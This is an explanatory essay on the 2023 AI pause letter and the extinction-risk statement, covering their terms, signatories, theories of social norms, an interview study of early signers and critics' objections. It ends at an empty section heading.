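# The 2023 AI pause letter and extinction-risk statement: who signed, who responded, and whether research norms changed

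## The two texts and what would count as a change in research norms

In the spring of 2023, two non-profit organisations published short texts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and invited people to sign them. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from new technology, published what is usually called the pause letter. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a single sentence, called the extinction statement here, that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI scientists signed both texts, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies that build the most capable systems, signed the extinction statement.

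Neither organisation could give anyone orders. Unless governments acted on them, the texts could change how people do AI research only by changing what researchers and their employers think they ought to do, or think others expect of them. Social scientists call these shared expectations norms. Finding out whether the norms of AI research changed after 2023 requires first deciding what would count as a change.

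Both texts appeared within three months of 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The pause letter is dated 22 March, but the press reported it on 29 March, and an embargoed copy reached social media before the institute was ready. The institute published a page answering questions about the letter on 31 March and a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, on 12 April. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May.

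### The pause letter, clause by clause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) opens by arguing that advanced AI is not being planned for with enough care. It cites the Asilomar AI Principles, guidelines from a conference the institute held in 2017, which call for care in proportion to how much advanced AI might change. Instead, the letter says, laboratories are in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can reliably predict or control. It then raises four questions, about machine-made propaganda, the automation of all jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control over civilisation. The letter says that "unelected tech leaders" must not settle these matters, and that powerful AI should be developed only once there is good reason to be confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable,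 with stronger reasons required for larger possible effects.

The pause letter then quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to have independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The drafters replied, "We agree. That point is now."

The letter's central request is therefore that all AI laboratories immediately pause, "for at least 6 months", the training of any system "more powerful than GPT-4". Training is the long computation that produces a model from data, and engineers call one such computation a training run. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff explained that they did not want to halt AI research in general or products already on the market, and that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors".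 Laboratories could go on selling and studying their existing models, and the drafters wanted them to make those models more accurate, easier to interpret and more robust. The letter sets no maximum length for the pause and contains no procedure for deciding when training may resume.

Under the letter's terms, the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include "all key actors". Both conditions address competition, since a company that stops training while its rivals continue falls behind without making anyone safer. The Future of Life Institute wrote that it believed the laboratories themselves would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, which a public commitment by all of them would relieve. It offered no evidence about what the laboratories wanted. The drafters also did not explain how anyone would verify the pause, as Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day the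 story broke. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", meaning a temporary halt with the force of law.

Laboratories and independent experts were to use the six months to write shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI, which outside experts would then audit and oversee. Systems built under the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of a criminal court and a very demanding one for software that nobody fully understands. The supporting footnote cites principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which require only that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". That standard is much weaker, and the letter does not reconcile the two.

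In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on seven governance measures:

1. new and capable regulatory authorities for AI;
2. oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power;
3. provenance and watermarking systems, which help people tell real material from synthetic and trace leaked models;
4. a system of auditing and certification;
5. liability for harm that AI causes;
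6. public money for technical research on AI safety;
7. institutions with the resources to cope with economic and political disruption, above all disruption to democracy.

The Future of Life Institute conceded that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would direct political will towards it. The letter closes by citing other technologies that society has halted, including human cloning, as precedents.

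Institute staff wrote the text in consultation with AI experts and the heads of several non-profit groups. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern machine learning, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The other signatories saw the text only when the institute asked them to sign. The companies that would have to stop therefore had no evident part in setting the terms.

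### Why "more powerful than GPT-4" needs a measure

To comply, a laboratory would have had to know before starting a training run whether the resulting model would be more powerful than GPT-4. It could not know this directly, because developers discover what a model can do by testing it once training is well under way or complete, and by then they have already done what the letter asked them not to do. Power also has no single scale, since one model may write better programs while another reasons better about medicine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related complaint that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*).

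The institute's answer was to count computation. A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it learns by changing them again and again in response to text. Every change costs arithmetic. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run, which engineers state in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for language models is

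training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text would need about 6 × 10²³ operations. One can reach roughly the same total from the hardware side, by multiplying the number of chips by their effective speed and by the running time. This is what makes training compute attractive for a pause. A developer can calculate it in advance, and an inspector with access to the data centre could check the claim afterwards.

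The Future of Life Institute said most researchers agreed that training compute was "currently" a good proxy for how powerful a model is, so a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold. The institute named no figure, and it would have struggled to base one on GPT-4 because OpenAI had left the model's training compute out of its technical report. The word "currently" was a sensible qualification, because the same number of operations yields a more capable model as training methods improve. A fixed threshold therefore slowly goes out of date, though perhaps not by much in six months. On the same page, the staff also described the pause as applying to models "larger than GPT-4", although a model's size, training compute and power are different things.

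An early version of the letter listed GPT-5 among the systems to halt and described it as already in training. Altman replied in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. The published text does not mention GPT-5, so each developer had to judge whether the request applied to its current work.

### The extinction statement

The idea for the second text came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge. In *Facing ai extinction*, an April 2023 comment piece for New Scientist, Krueger (2023) asked why so many of his colleagues played down the danger when computing pioneers such as Alan Turing had warned of it. He later gave part of an answer to a Canadian parliamentary committee, testifying that for most of his time in the field, human extinction from AI was "a taboo topic" and researchers feared for their careers if they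 raised it. This is one man's recollection, and he campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI. But it explains why he proposed a single sentence, which might draw in people who would never agree on a programme, rather than a long letter that gives each reader many things to disagree with.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* consists of 22 words under a short preamble. The signatories endorsed only those words, which hold that mitigating the danger of human extinction from AI "should be a global priority", together with other threats to whole societies, and give pandemics and nuclear war as examples. In the preamble, the center grants that experts and the public already discuss many urgent risks from AI, but adds that people still find it "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. The center wanted the statement to remove this obstacle and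 to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the worry. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A hundred professors who each confide the same fear to a friend have no common knowledge of it, but they come close once they all sign one public list.

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, defended the brevity by saying that longer statements can bury their message and that, as Meyer quotes him, "people might object to small details". HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* summarises a similar reason he gave the New York Times, that the sentence was meant to unite experts who might differ on specifics. He also described it as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders, who had so far voiced concern only in private. People with very different views of the risk could agree with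 the sentence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless humanity makes a desperate effort to prevent it, called it "a tent large enough to include me" in Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI*. He said it sounds equally true to someone who thinks the problem is more or less under control.

The extinction statement's broad support came without any commitment to act. The statement says that the risk should be mitigated, but not whether companies, legislatures or individual scientists should do it, or how, or by when. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini complained in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* that it left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and no possible action to take. Meyer suspected that this vagueness was part of the appeal for company heads, who could sign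 without limiting their future options. Hendrycks told Meyer's colleague that he hoped the text would prompt further thought about policies. He went further in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), calling for guardrails, new institutions and international effort on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but the signatories had endorsed only the statement itself.

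### What a norm is

Much of the modern literature on how norms arise comes from the study of states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Norms differ from other rules in having a quality the paper calls "oughtness". A doctor who treats a wounded enemy soldier follows a norm, and others would think badly of one who refused, whereas a driver who slows down on ice follows a rule of prudence.

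Nobody can observe an "ought" directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for indirect evidence of a norm. People disapprove when someone breaks a norm, and they praise compliance or, once the norm is very old, don't react to it at all. Those who break a norm also tend to explain themselves. The United States, for example, went to some trouble to justify its continued use of land mines in South Korea, which it would not have needed to do without an emerging norm against them. The example also shows why Finnemore and Sikkink insist on separating the existence of a norm from changes in behaviour, since the norm existed even though the United States kept its mines.

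On this account, norms have a life cycle that begins with people who try to persuade others from some organisational base, as Henry Dunant did for the protection of the war-wounded through what became the Red Cross. If a critical mass of actors is persuaded, the norm passes a tipping point and spreads by imitation, in what is called a cascade. Finally, people internalise it and stop arguing about it. In empirical studies, the tipping point comes when roughly a third of all states have adopted the norm, or later, and many proposed norms never reach it. It took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, but some forty-eight more adopted it in the following twenty years.

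A threshold of one third means little for AI companies, because only a handful can train a model beyond GPT-4. The idea of a critical state, one whose refusal would defeat the purpose of the norm, is more useful. Britain and France were critical to banning land mines because they produced them, while a country that neither made nor used them was not. By that standard, every company able to train a more powerful model was critical to the pause, as the drafters' phrase "all key actors" implies. Still, the norm against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty, so a norm can spread despite one holdout.

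In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm more exactly, in terms of what the people who comply believe and prefer. A rule for a certain type of situation is a social norm in a population if enough people know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must have an empirical expectation, the belief that enough others follow the rule, and a normative expectation, the belief that enough others expect them to follow it and are perhaps ready to punish them if they don't. Someone who loses either belief no longer prefers to follow the rule. A rule can therefore be a norm even when nobody is following it, because many people may be willing to follow it but see no sign that others will.

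Bicchieri illustrates the point with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested players end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. If cooperating means holding off a training run and defecting means going ahead, this is close to the institute's picture of the laboratories. A player who follows a norm of cooperation instead ranks joint cooperation first, joint defection second, defecting alone third, and cooperating alone last. She therefore does best to cooperate if she expects the other player to cooperate, and to defect if she expects the other to defect.

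This helps explain the pause letter's demand for verification. Bicchieri observes that where a norm governs private conduct, public support for it can coexist with many private breaches, because nobody sees them. Training runs take place inside company data centres. If outsiders cannot check a company's promise, its rivals have little reason to believe it, and so little reason to keep their own.

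Her account is also relevant to the extinction statement. People can misjudge what their peers think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. In the early 1970s, researchers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All the landlords interviewed said yes, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Bicchieri argues that pluralistic ignorance can sustain a norm long after most people have come to dislike it. If AI researchers in early 2023 privately worried about extinction but thought colleagues would find this embarrassing, a public list of names was a good remedy. Krueger's testimony and the talk of a "coming-out" suggest that some researchers were in that position, though a few recollections are not enough to tell how many.

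### Four tests

A research norm is an expectation that researchers share about what they should and shouldn't do. Most of them follow it because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same. Four signs would indicate that such a norm had formed around dangerous AI research.

For research norms to change, researchers would have to speak openly about the risk. Bicchieri's definition requires people to know the rule, and it is hard to learn a rule about a danger that colleagues won't discuss. Open discussion alone is a weak sign of change, because a profession can discuss a hazard for decades without changing its practices.

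A change in research norms would require a stated expectation that an identifiable group will refrain from doing something specific, and the group would have to recognise that the expectation applies to it. If a developer trains a larger model and feels obliged to justify doing so, much as the United States has felt obliged to justify keeping land mines, that is good evidence of such an expectation.

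Restraint would count as evidence of a changed norm only if a company gave up revenue, time or a lead over a rival. Social norms in Bicchieri's sense often run against narrow self-interest, and people follow them partly because others do. She contrasts them with brushing her teeth, which she would do anyway. A company that planned no larger training run could have observed a six-month pause without changing anything. If companies gave up nothing, that would not prove that no norm existed, since people may accept a norm and break it, but it would show that the norm was weak when it conflicted with their interests.

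The last sign is penalties for those who do not hold back. These need not be legal. Bicchieri mentions gossip, open censure and ostracism, and she allows that some people comply without any threat. The absence of penalties is therefore weak evidence against a norm if nobody breaks the rule, but much stronger evidence if people break it publicly and nobody minds.

For example, a biologist reviewing a rival's unpublished manuscript for a journal finds the solution to a problem that has held up her own work for a year. Scientists talk openly about reviewers who steal ideas, and journals tell reviewers to keep manuscripts confidential and not to exploit them. She doesn't use the solution, though this may delay her work by months and perhaps lose her the credit for a discovery. If she cheats and the author finds out, the editor stops sending her papers and her colleagues hear about it. This case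 passes all four tests, and would even if a few reviewers got away with theft. Backing up data every evening does not pass them, because although everyone recommends it, she would do it even if nobody else did, and a colleague who forgets is merely careless.

The wording of the extinction statement could pass only the test of open speech, and it could do so almost automatically, since signing it was an act of open speech. It could not pass the other tests, because an executive could sign it and approve a larger training run the same day without contradicting it.

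The pause letter could also meet the test of open speech, since it states an expectation of restraint with an addressee, a forbidden act and a minimum period. Its wording cannot show whether the addressees recognised that expectation as binding on them. It is also somewhat unclear which expectation to look for, because a norm covers a recurring type of situation and a six-month halt happens once. The lasting norm in the letter is the rule set out before the call for a halt, that nobody should build a more powerful system without well-founded confidence in its safety, together with the demand for outside audit. A developer could have ignored the six months and still adopted part of that norm, for instance by submitting to independent review before its next large training run.

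No text can produce costly restraint or penalties by itself, because people have to carry them out. To support restraint, the drafters asked for verification and the participation of every key actor. The only penalties they proposed would come from the state, through a moratorium and liability for harm. Bicchieri would class both as legal rules, which rest on formal sanctions, rather than as social norms. The letter contains no guidance on what researchers themselves should do about a laboratory that kept training, or on whether a signatory should object, resign or keep working if her own employer began a larger run.

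## Who signed, who declined, and what signatories meant

News reports of both texts led with the signatories' names, and the two lists are the earliest evidence of whether either text influenced anyone. The lists need careful reading because the published totals for the pause letter conflict, and some of its signatories disagreed with most of it.

### How many people signed

On 29 March 2023, Fortune counted more than 1,100 names under the pause letter. Global Relay's *Musk and global tech experts urge pause in AI development* put the total above 1,400 within a day of publication, by which time the Future of Life Institute had paused the list "due to high demand". Two days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) reported that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. Those two groups alone came to about three times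 Fortune's total, though the institute's staff kept revising the page and the figures may be slightly later than its date. The staff did not explain how they had checked job titles, and the chief executives may include people who run one-person companies.

The larger totals are harder to reconcile. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported over 50,000 signatures in fewer than two months. In August 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave the total as 31,810, although it had kept inviting new signatures. The most likely explanation is that the first figure counts every signature submitted and the second only those the institute published. The institute says that every signature it publishes on an open letter goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of its vetting team. If that accounts for the gap, more than a third of the early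 submissions never reached the public list. This is an inference, and the paper's figure may simply be wrong.

When the embargoed letter leaked onto social media, people began signing it with other people's names. One false signature was that of Sam Altman, whose company had built GPT-4, the model the letter took as its limit. By 31 March the Future of Life Institute had tightened its checks, but it vouched only for the signatories "on top of the list". Under the system it now describes for its open letters, a signature counts as "verified" only if staff have been in direct contact with the signatory or have found a public declaration of support. For everyone else, a published name means that somebody confirmed an email address and a reviewer saw nothing wrong.

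The extinction statement had fewer signatories and no comparable embarrassment. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or through personal contact. At release, CIO Dive counted more than 300 of them and another press account more than 350, a difference that a few late additions could explain. The center sorted signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures", whereas the institute invited the general public to sign the pause letter. The letter's much larger total therefore doesn't show which text had more support among researchers.

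### Who signed which text

Who signed matters more for research norms than how many signed, because only a few companies could train a system more powerful than GPT-4. The table groups some of the leading figures by what they signed.

| Signed | Leading figures |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark (president of the Future of Life Institute), Emad Mostaque (then head of Stability AI) |
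| Pause letter only | Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak (co-founder of Apple), the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the AI researcher Gary Marcus |
| Extinction statement only | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Geoffrey Hinton, Bill Gates |
| Neither text | Yann LeCun (then at Meta) and Meta's leaders |

The press notice that AAP (2023) carried on 29 March listed Musk and Wozniak among the pause letter's main co-signatories. Neither man appears among the hundreds of names that the Center for AI Safety displayed under the extinction statement in October 2024. An entry based on a missing name is less certain, but the organisations behind the letter and the statement both put their famous supporters first, and neither had any reason to hide one.

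Leading AI scientists who signed the letter usually signed the statement as well. EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, a trade site's copy of the letter, lists 28 leading signatories, and 16 of them also appear on the center's 2024 list of statement signatories. Five of those 16 had ties to the Future of Life Institute, so the overlap overstates the agreement between two independent groups of experts. Most of the 12 who are not on the center's list came from business, politics or public life, such as Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, and Craig Peters, the head of Getty Images. The main exceptions are John Hopfield, who invented an early kind of neural network, and Marcus.

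The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic acted differently from those scientists. They are not among the letter's leading names, but two months later all three signed a sentence that ranked the danger with nuclear war, so they did not stay off the letter because they thought the risk too remote to mention. The obvious difference between the texts is that the letter would have required their companies to stop work. They were like the critical states in the land-mine treaty, and they agreed with the description of the problem but not with the proposed remedy.

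Gates made the same distinction, though he did not run a frontier laboratory. He did not sign the pause letter, and he said in April 2023 that asking one particular group to pause would not solve the challenges AI raised. He did sign the extinction statement, which asked no group to pause. His name was missing from the Center for AI Safety's list the day after the statement's release, but by October 2024 it was eighth. He may have signed late, or the center may have taken some time to confirm his signature.

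The Center for AI Safety pointed out Meta's absence in its own press release, in a list of the companies whose executives had signed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that LeCun had not signed either, although he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, with Hinton and Bengio. A research scientist and a director of marketing science at Meta did sign at some point, but neither could speak for the company. CIO Dive also found no signatories from Amazon or from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use.

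The missing signatures limited how much the statement could help coordination. A public list makes it common knowledge who did not sign as well as who did. A manager at Google who wondered whether every rival would accept some restraint could see that Meta's leaders had not endorsed even a 22-word statement that imposed no obligations.

### What a signature cost

A signature is better evidence of a changed norm if the signatory had something to lose by signing. Little direct testimony exists about what signatories risked, so it has to be inferred from each person's position.

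Altman, Hassabis and Amodei probably risked little by signing. Admitting that their products might contribute to human extinction could have unsettled customers or invited regulation, but because the three signed together, none of them looked more worried about his own company than his competitors did about theirs. They may even have gained influence with lawmakers, who tend to listen to an industry that raises its own dangers. An insincere executive could have signed just as easily, so the signatures alone don't show whether the three were sincere.

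Musk also gave up very little by signing. He was not training a rival to GPT-4 at the time, so a six-month pause would not have set him back. He launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year. The Future of Life Institute answered a version of this worry by arguing that six months was too short for others to "catch-up". That may well be right, but it shows only that Musk would have gained little from a pause, not that he would have given anything up.

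Mostaque, who ran the AI developer Stability AI, signed both texts. On the day the story broke, he posted that he did not agree with everything in the letter. PetaPixel's *Elon Musk and Tech Experts Call for a Pause on ‘Dangerous’ AI* (2023) reproduced the post. In it, he worried about the race between developers as H100s, Nvidia's new chips for training large models, arrived. He also pointed out that the request was "only for largest models". Stability AI was known for its image generator, so the pause would mostly have applied to other companies.

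The signatories most likely to have risked something by signing were Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, three researchers little known outside the field. They worked at DeepMind, as the company was then called, and were publicly asking their own employer to halt its largest training runs two months before its head signed a public warning about AI. Krakovna had also helped found the Future of Life Institute, so her views must have been known already. EMSNow's list of 28 leading signatories includes all three researchers but no employee of OpenAI or Anthropic.

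The three DeepMind researchers who signed the letter kept their jobs, at least in the short run. All three appear on the Center for AI Safety's list of 31 May 2023 as Google DeepMind staff, Kumar with a more senior title than he had on the letter. Their chief executive's name was near the top of the same list, and more than a dozen OpenAI employees signed alongside Altman and the firm's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. By then, signing had become the safe choice for a junior researcher at either company. This change in what people could say at work supports part of Krueger's complaint about the old taboo, but the signatures are much weaker evidence that any of these employees would have objected to the next training run.

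University professors had no training runs to give up, but they risked their reputations by signing. With the letter, part of that risk was endorsing claims they did not believe, and a surprising number accepted it.

### What the early signatories said

The only close look at the signatories' reasons for signing comes from coursework. In the spring of 2023, Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find. They also emailed nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection, since those messages were sure to arrive. They asked each person for a half-hour interview and offered two questionnaires to anyone too busy to talk.

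The students sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions, and spoke with 21 signatories. The respondents came from five continents and included retired academics, working researchers, law professors and company heads. Most of the conversations took place between late April and early May, before the extinction statement appeared. The people they quoted read and approved what the students wrote about them.

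Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that "anybody that signed that letter would actually expect a six-month pause". Several also rejected the request itself. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, who directs research at an AI institute at Northeastern University, thought the letter asked for the wrong thing and gave the wrong reasons. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

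Benjamin Rosman, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of the Witwatersrand in South Africa, gave the students the best explanation of how someone could sign without agreeing with the whole letter. He said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so one weighs it up, and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Most people sign most petitions this way, so a signature on the letter doesn't show that the signatory agreed with every clause.

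Some respondents wanted the pause the letter asked for. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry at the University of British Columbia who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to step back and let everybody breathe. James Koppel, who had done research on programming tools at MIT, wanted more than a pause. He did not think systems more powerful than GPT-4 were safe to build at all, and he argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to try. But at most a few respondents shared the letter's focus on existential risk. Vardi told the students that "doomsday is not upon us" and that people should deal with the dangers already in front of them.

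If they did not expect a pause, they must have wanted something else, and Struckman and Kupiec sort their hopes by audience.

Some signatories were addressing the developers, whom they did not think wicked. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, said the firms feared a winner-take-all contest and did not trust one another to stop. Reiner hoped the letter would give "some cover to companies for being cautious", so that a firm could slow down without looking weak. He believed the companies had slowed, but admitted this was impossible to know. Perilli thought this naive, because he believed that anyone who saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver human-level AI would not let a group of researchers or ethicists get in the way.

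Others were thinking about governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, expected a thousand signatures to achieve nothing by themselves, but they might attract the attention of regulators, from whom he expected a good deal. John Edwards of Aston University doubted that governments understood technology as more than a source of tax revenue. Phillip Isola, who studies machine learning at MIT, was encouraged by how quickly the Biden administration was moving, though he expected it to make mistakes.

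Nearly everyone cared most about reaching the public. Baeza-Yates had objections to the letter but signed because the famous names gave it "a potential for public impact". Vardi valued it as the first time many technology leaders, some from industry, had said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Joe Kwon, whose research aims to make models behave as expected in new situations, said he would be happy with the public attention even if the moratorium failed.

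The letter emphasised minds that might outnumber and replace us, but the early signatories interviewed were mostly worried about other things. Most mentioned job losses, and several talked about false information, voice-cloning fraud, emotional attachment to chatbots, and the concentration of power in a handful of companies. Winfield was angry about the treatment of poorly paid workers abroad who screen violent content for technology firms. Very few interviewees brought up the environment.

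### What the interviews imply about norms

Everyone Struckman and Kupiec heard from thought that AI was moving too fast, and nobody wanted to leave it entirely to the market. Respondents agreed more about changing the culture of the field than about how strictly governments should regulate it.

Winfield called the industry's habits "bad engineering" and asked the students to imagine a railway run on the motto "move fast and break things". Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, said that a civil engineer with a new bridge design does not build it and let the public try it out. He recalled that unexpected behavior from a system had been exciting in his early days, but said it was less appealing once the system was a product available to the world.

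In these remarks, Barto and Winfield were telling their own profession what research norms it ought to follow. Respondents differed over who should be restricted. Isola would have been more comfortable if the work went on only in research settings, Barto wanted strict rules for industry that left research alone, and Rosman wanted to keep the largest models away from the general public. Vardi, Isola and an anonymous respondent, with varying confidence, raised the possibility of controlling advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons. None of these proposals centred on a six-month halt to training.

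The early signatories believed that developers ought to be more careful, but most did not expect them to pause, because, as Kuipers explained, the companies distrusted one another. In Bicchieri's terms, the signatories could supply a normative expectation but not an empirical one. This was a serious weakness in a letter meant to reassure rivals, since a company deciding whether to halt its next training run had little reason to expect others to stop if even the letter's first supporters did not.

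The letter could still strengthen the normative expectation by showing developers that many respected people disapproved of the race. But the signatories shared only unease about speed and a wish for more care and some form of regulation. That expectation is so loose that developers could easily acknowledge it and would find it hard to violate. It falls well short of the specific restraint that the second of the four tests requires.

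The 37 replies support only limited conclusions. The students admitted to "an exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias". They wrote the paper for a class, and no journal reviewed it. The respondents were self-selected, and the emphasis on MIT makes them even less representative. The institute had also approached them personally in the weeks before publication, so we can learn little from them about the tens of thousands who signed later.

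The study has almost no evidence about those who refused. The students interviewed one non-signer, Yu-Ting Kuo, a former vice-president at Microsoft, mainly about his regrets over facial recognition software that governments could use against their citizens. Without a proper comparison group, the study cannot show whether signatories worried more than their colleagues or were just more willing to sign things. The timing is also a problem because by late April a month had passed without a general pause, and people who had privately hoped for one in March may have preferred to remember otherwise.

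Still, the main finding is hard to attribute to sampling. Early signatories who replied should, if anything, have been more committed to the letter than the average supporter. When people in that group say they never expected the pause, it is reasonable to doubt that many others did.

Six of the named participants also appear on the Center for AI Safety's 2024 list: Barto, Isola, Rosman, Vardi, the roboticist Alessandro Saffiotti and the philosopher Steve Petersen. Vardi had disagreed with nearly all of a letter about losing control of civilisation and had told the students to attend to present dangers, but he later signed a sentence about extinction. He may not have changed his mind, since someone can think a risk is distant and uncertain and still want governments to treat it as a priority. His case is a reason not to count every signature on the statement as a prediction of catastrophe,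 or even as a sign of much agreement about how likely one is.

### Tegmark's later account of the aim

Six months after the letter, Max Tegmark said its aim had been to make it safe for people to voice their concern, a purpose that would have suited many of these respondents. By that account, stopping the laboratories from training was never the main point, so the letter had not failed when they continued.

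The letter's text gives little support to the reading that it was meant to make AI risk a respectable subject. The Future of Life Institute placed the call for a pause at the top of the page, above the letter. The letter also asked for a minimum length for the pause, verification and a government moratorium, which that aim would not have required. It does not mention researchers who were afraid to speak.

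The Future of Life Institute's statements that spring also count against Tegmark. On 31 March its staff wrote that their "central hope" was for the competing companies to pause and coordinate on how to proceed more safely. They also said that the letter had given voice to "a huge undercurrent of concern", but they were answering a question about the public reaction and did not present this as the plan. Tegmark's own diagnosis at the time points the same way. In an interview about a month after he signed, as Struckman and Kupiec recount, he blamed the pace of AI on Moloch, a monster from an Allen Ginsberg poem whose name he used for competition nobody can escape alone. If competition is the problem, the remedy is for everyone to stop together, which permission to speak freely does not achieve.

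A more generous interpretation is that Tegmark may always have counted open discussion among the likely benefits and given it more weight once it was the benefit that had come about. People commonly shift emphasis this way when they look back on their own plans, usually without dishonesty. Campaigners also often ask for more than they expect to get, and the institute wrote in March that the proposed pause could help "channel the political will" for slower reforms.

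The Center for AI Safety has a stronger claim to the same aim, because it stated that aim in the preamble to the extinction statement, before anyone knew the result. Kwon had also told the students in April that public attention would satisfy him even without a moratorium. But Tegmark gave his account in September, after the six months had run out.

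## Arguments against the two texts, and the replies

Within days of the pause letter's publication, some researchers objected that its demands went too far, others that they didn't go far enough, and others that it focused on the wrong dangers. It matters whether these objections were sound, because developers had no good reason to accept an expectation of restraint if the case for it was bad. Sound or not, the objections also affected what researchers thought their peers expected of them.

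### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

The pause letter cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models, but the researchers who wrote it publicly objected to the letter. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

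The group replied at more length through DAIR (2023), a research institute that Mitchell's co-author Timnit Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, including watermarking, but thought it ignored that companies were already exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media and gathering power into a few hands. They also disliked the phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who think of software as a mind may trust it too much and may blame it for its builders' decisions. They therefore thought the letter shifted responsibility away from companies as well as using up attention.

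*A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in AI Snake Oil by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, matched each speculative harm in the letter with a present one. In response to the letter's question about machine-made propaganda, they argued that spreading lies is harder than writing them, and that careless reliance on AI was already misinforming people. For example, the news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41. They were less worried about AI replacing workers en masse than about companies using artists' work without paying for it. In response to the question about losing control of civilisation, they pointed to security holes that could let hackers take over a chatbot connected to someone's personal data. They accepted that people should think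 about the long term, but said that "sci-fi worries" had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources" from these problems.

Human rights and policy groups made similar complaints. In AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, Sarah Myers West said the letter distracted from regulation and enforcement people needed immediately. After the extinction statement, Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch suggested starting with the risks people already know about, in an MIT Technology Review article that Shabutdinov (2023) reposted. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* listed wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography among those risks. Nature's editors told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes.

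The Future of Life Institute answered that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs, and that it had supported the European Union's AI Act and other measures against them. Its staff wrote that the challenges were "not mutually exclusive". Hendrycks defended the extinction statement similarly, saying that societies can manage several risks at once.

These replies show that one person or organisation can care about both kinds of risk, which few of the critics had denied. The critics argued that newspapers have limited space, legislators limited time, and funders limited money. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested part of the question of whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks.

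### What the survey experiments found

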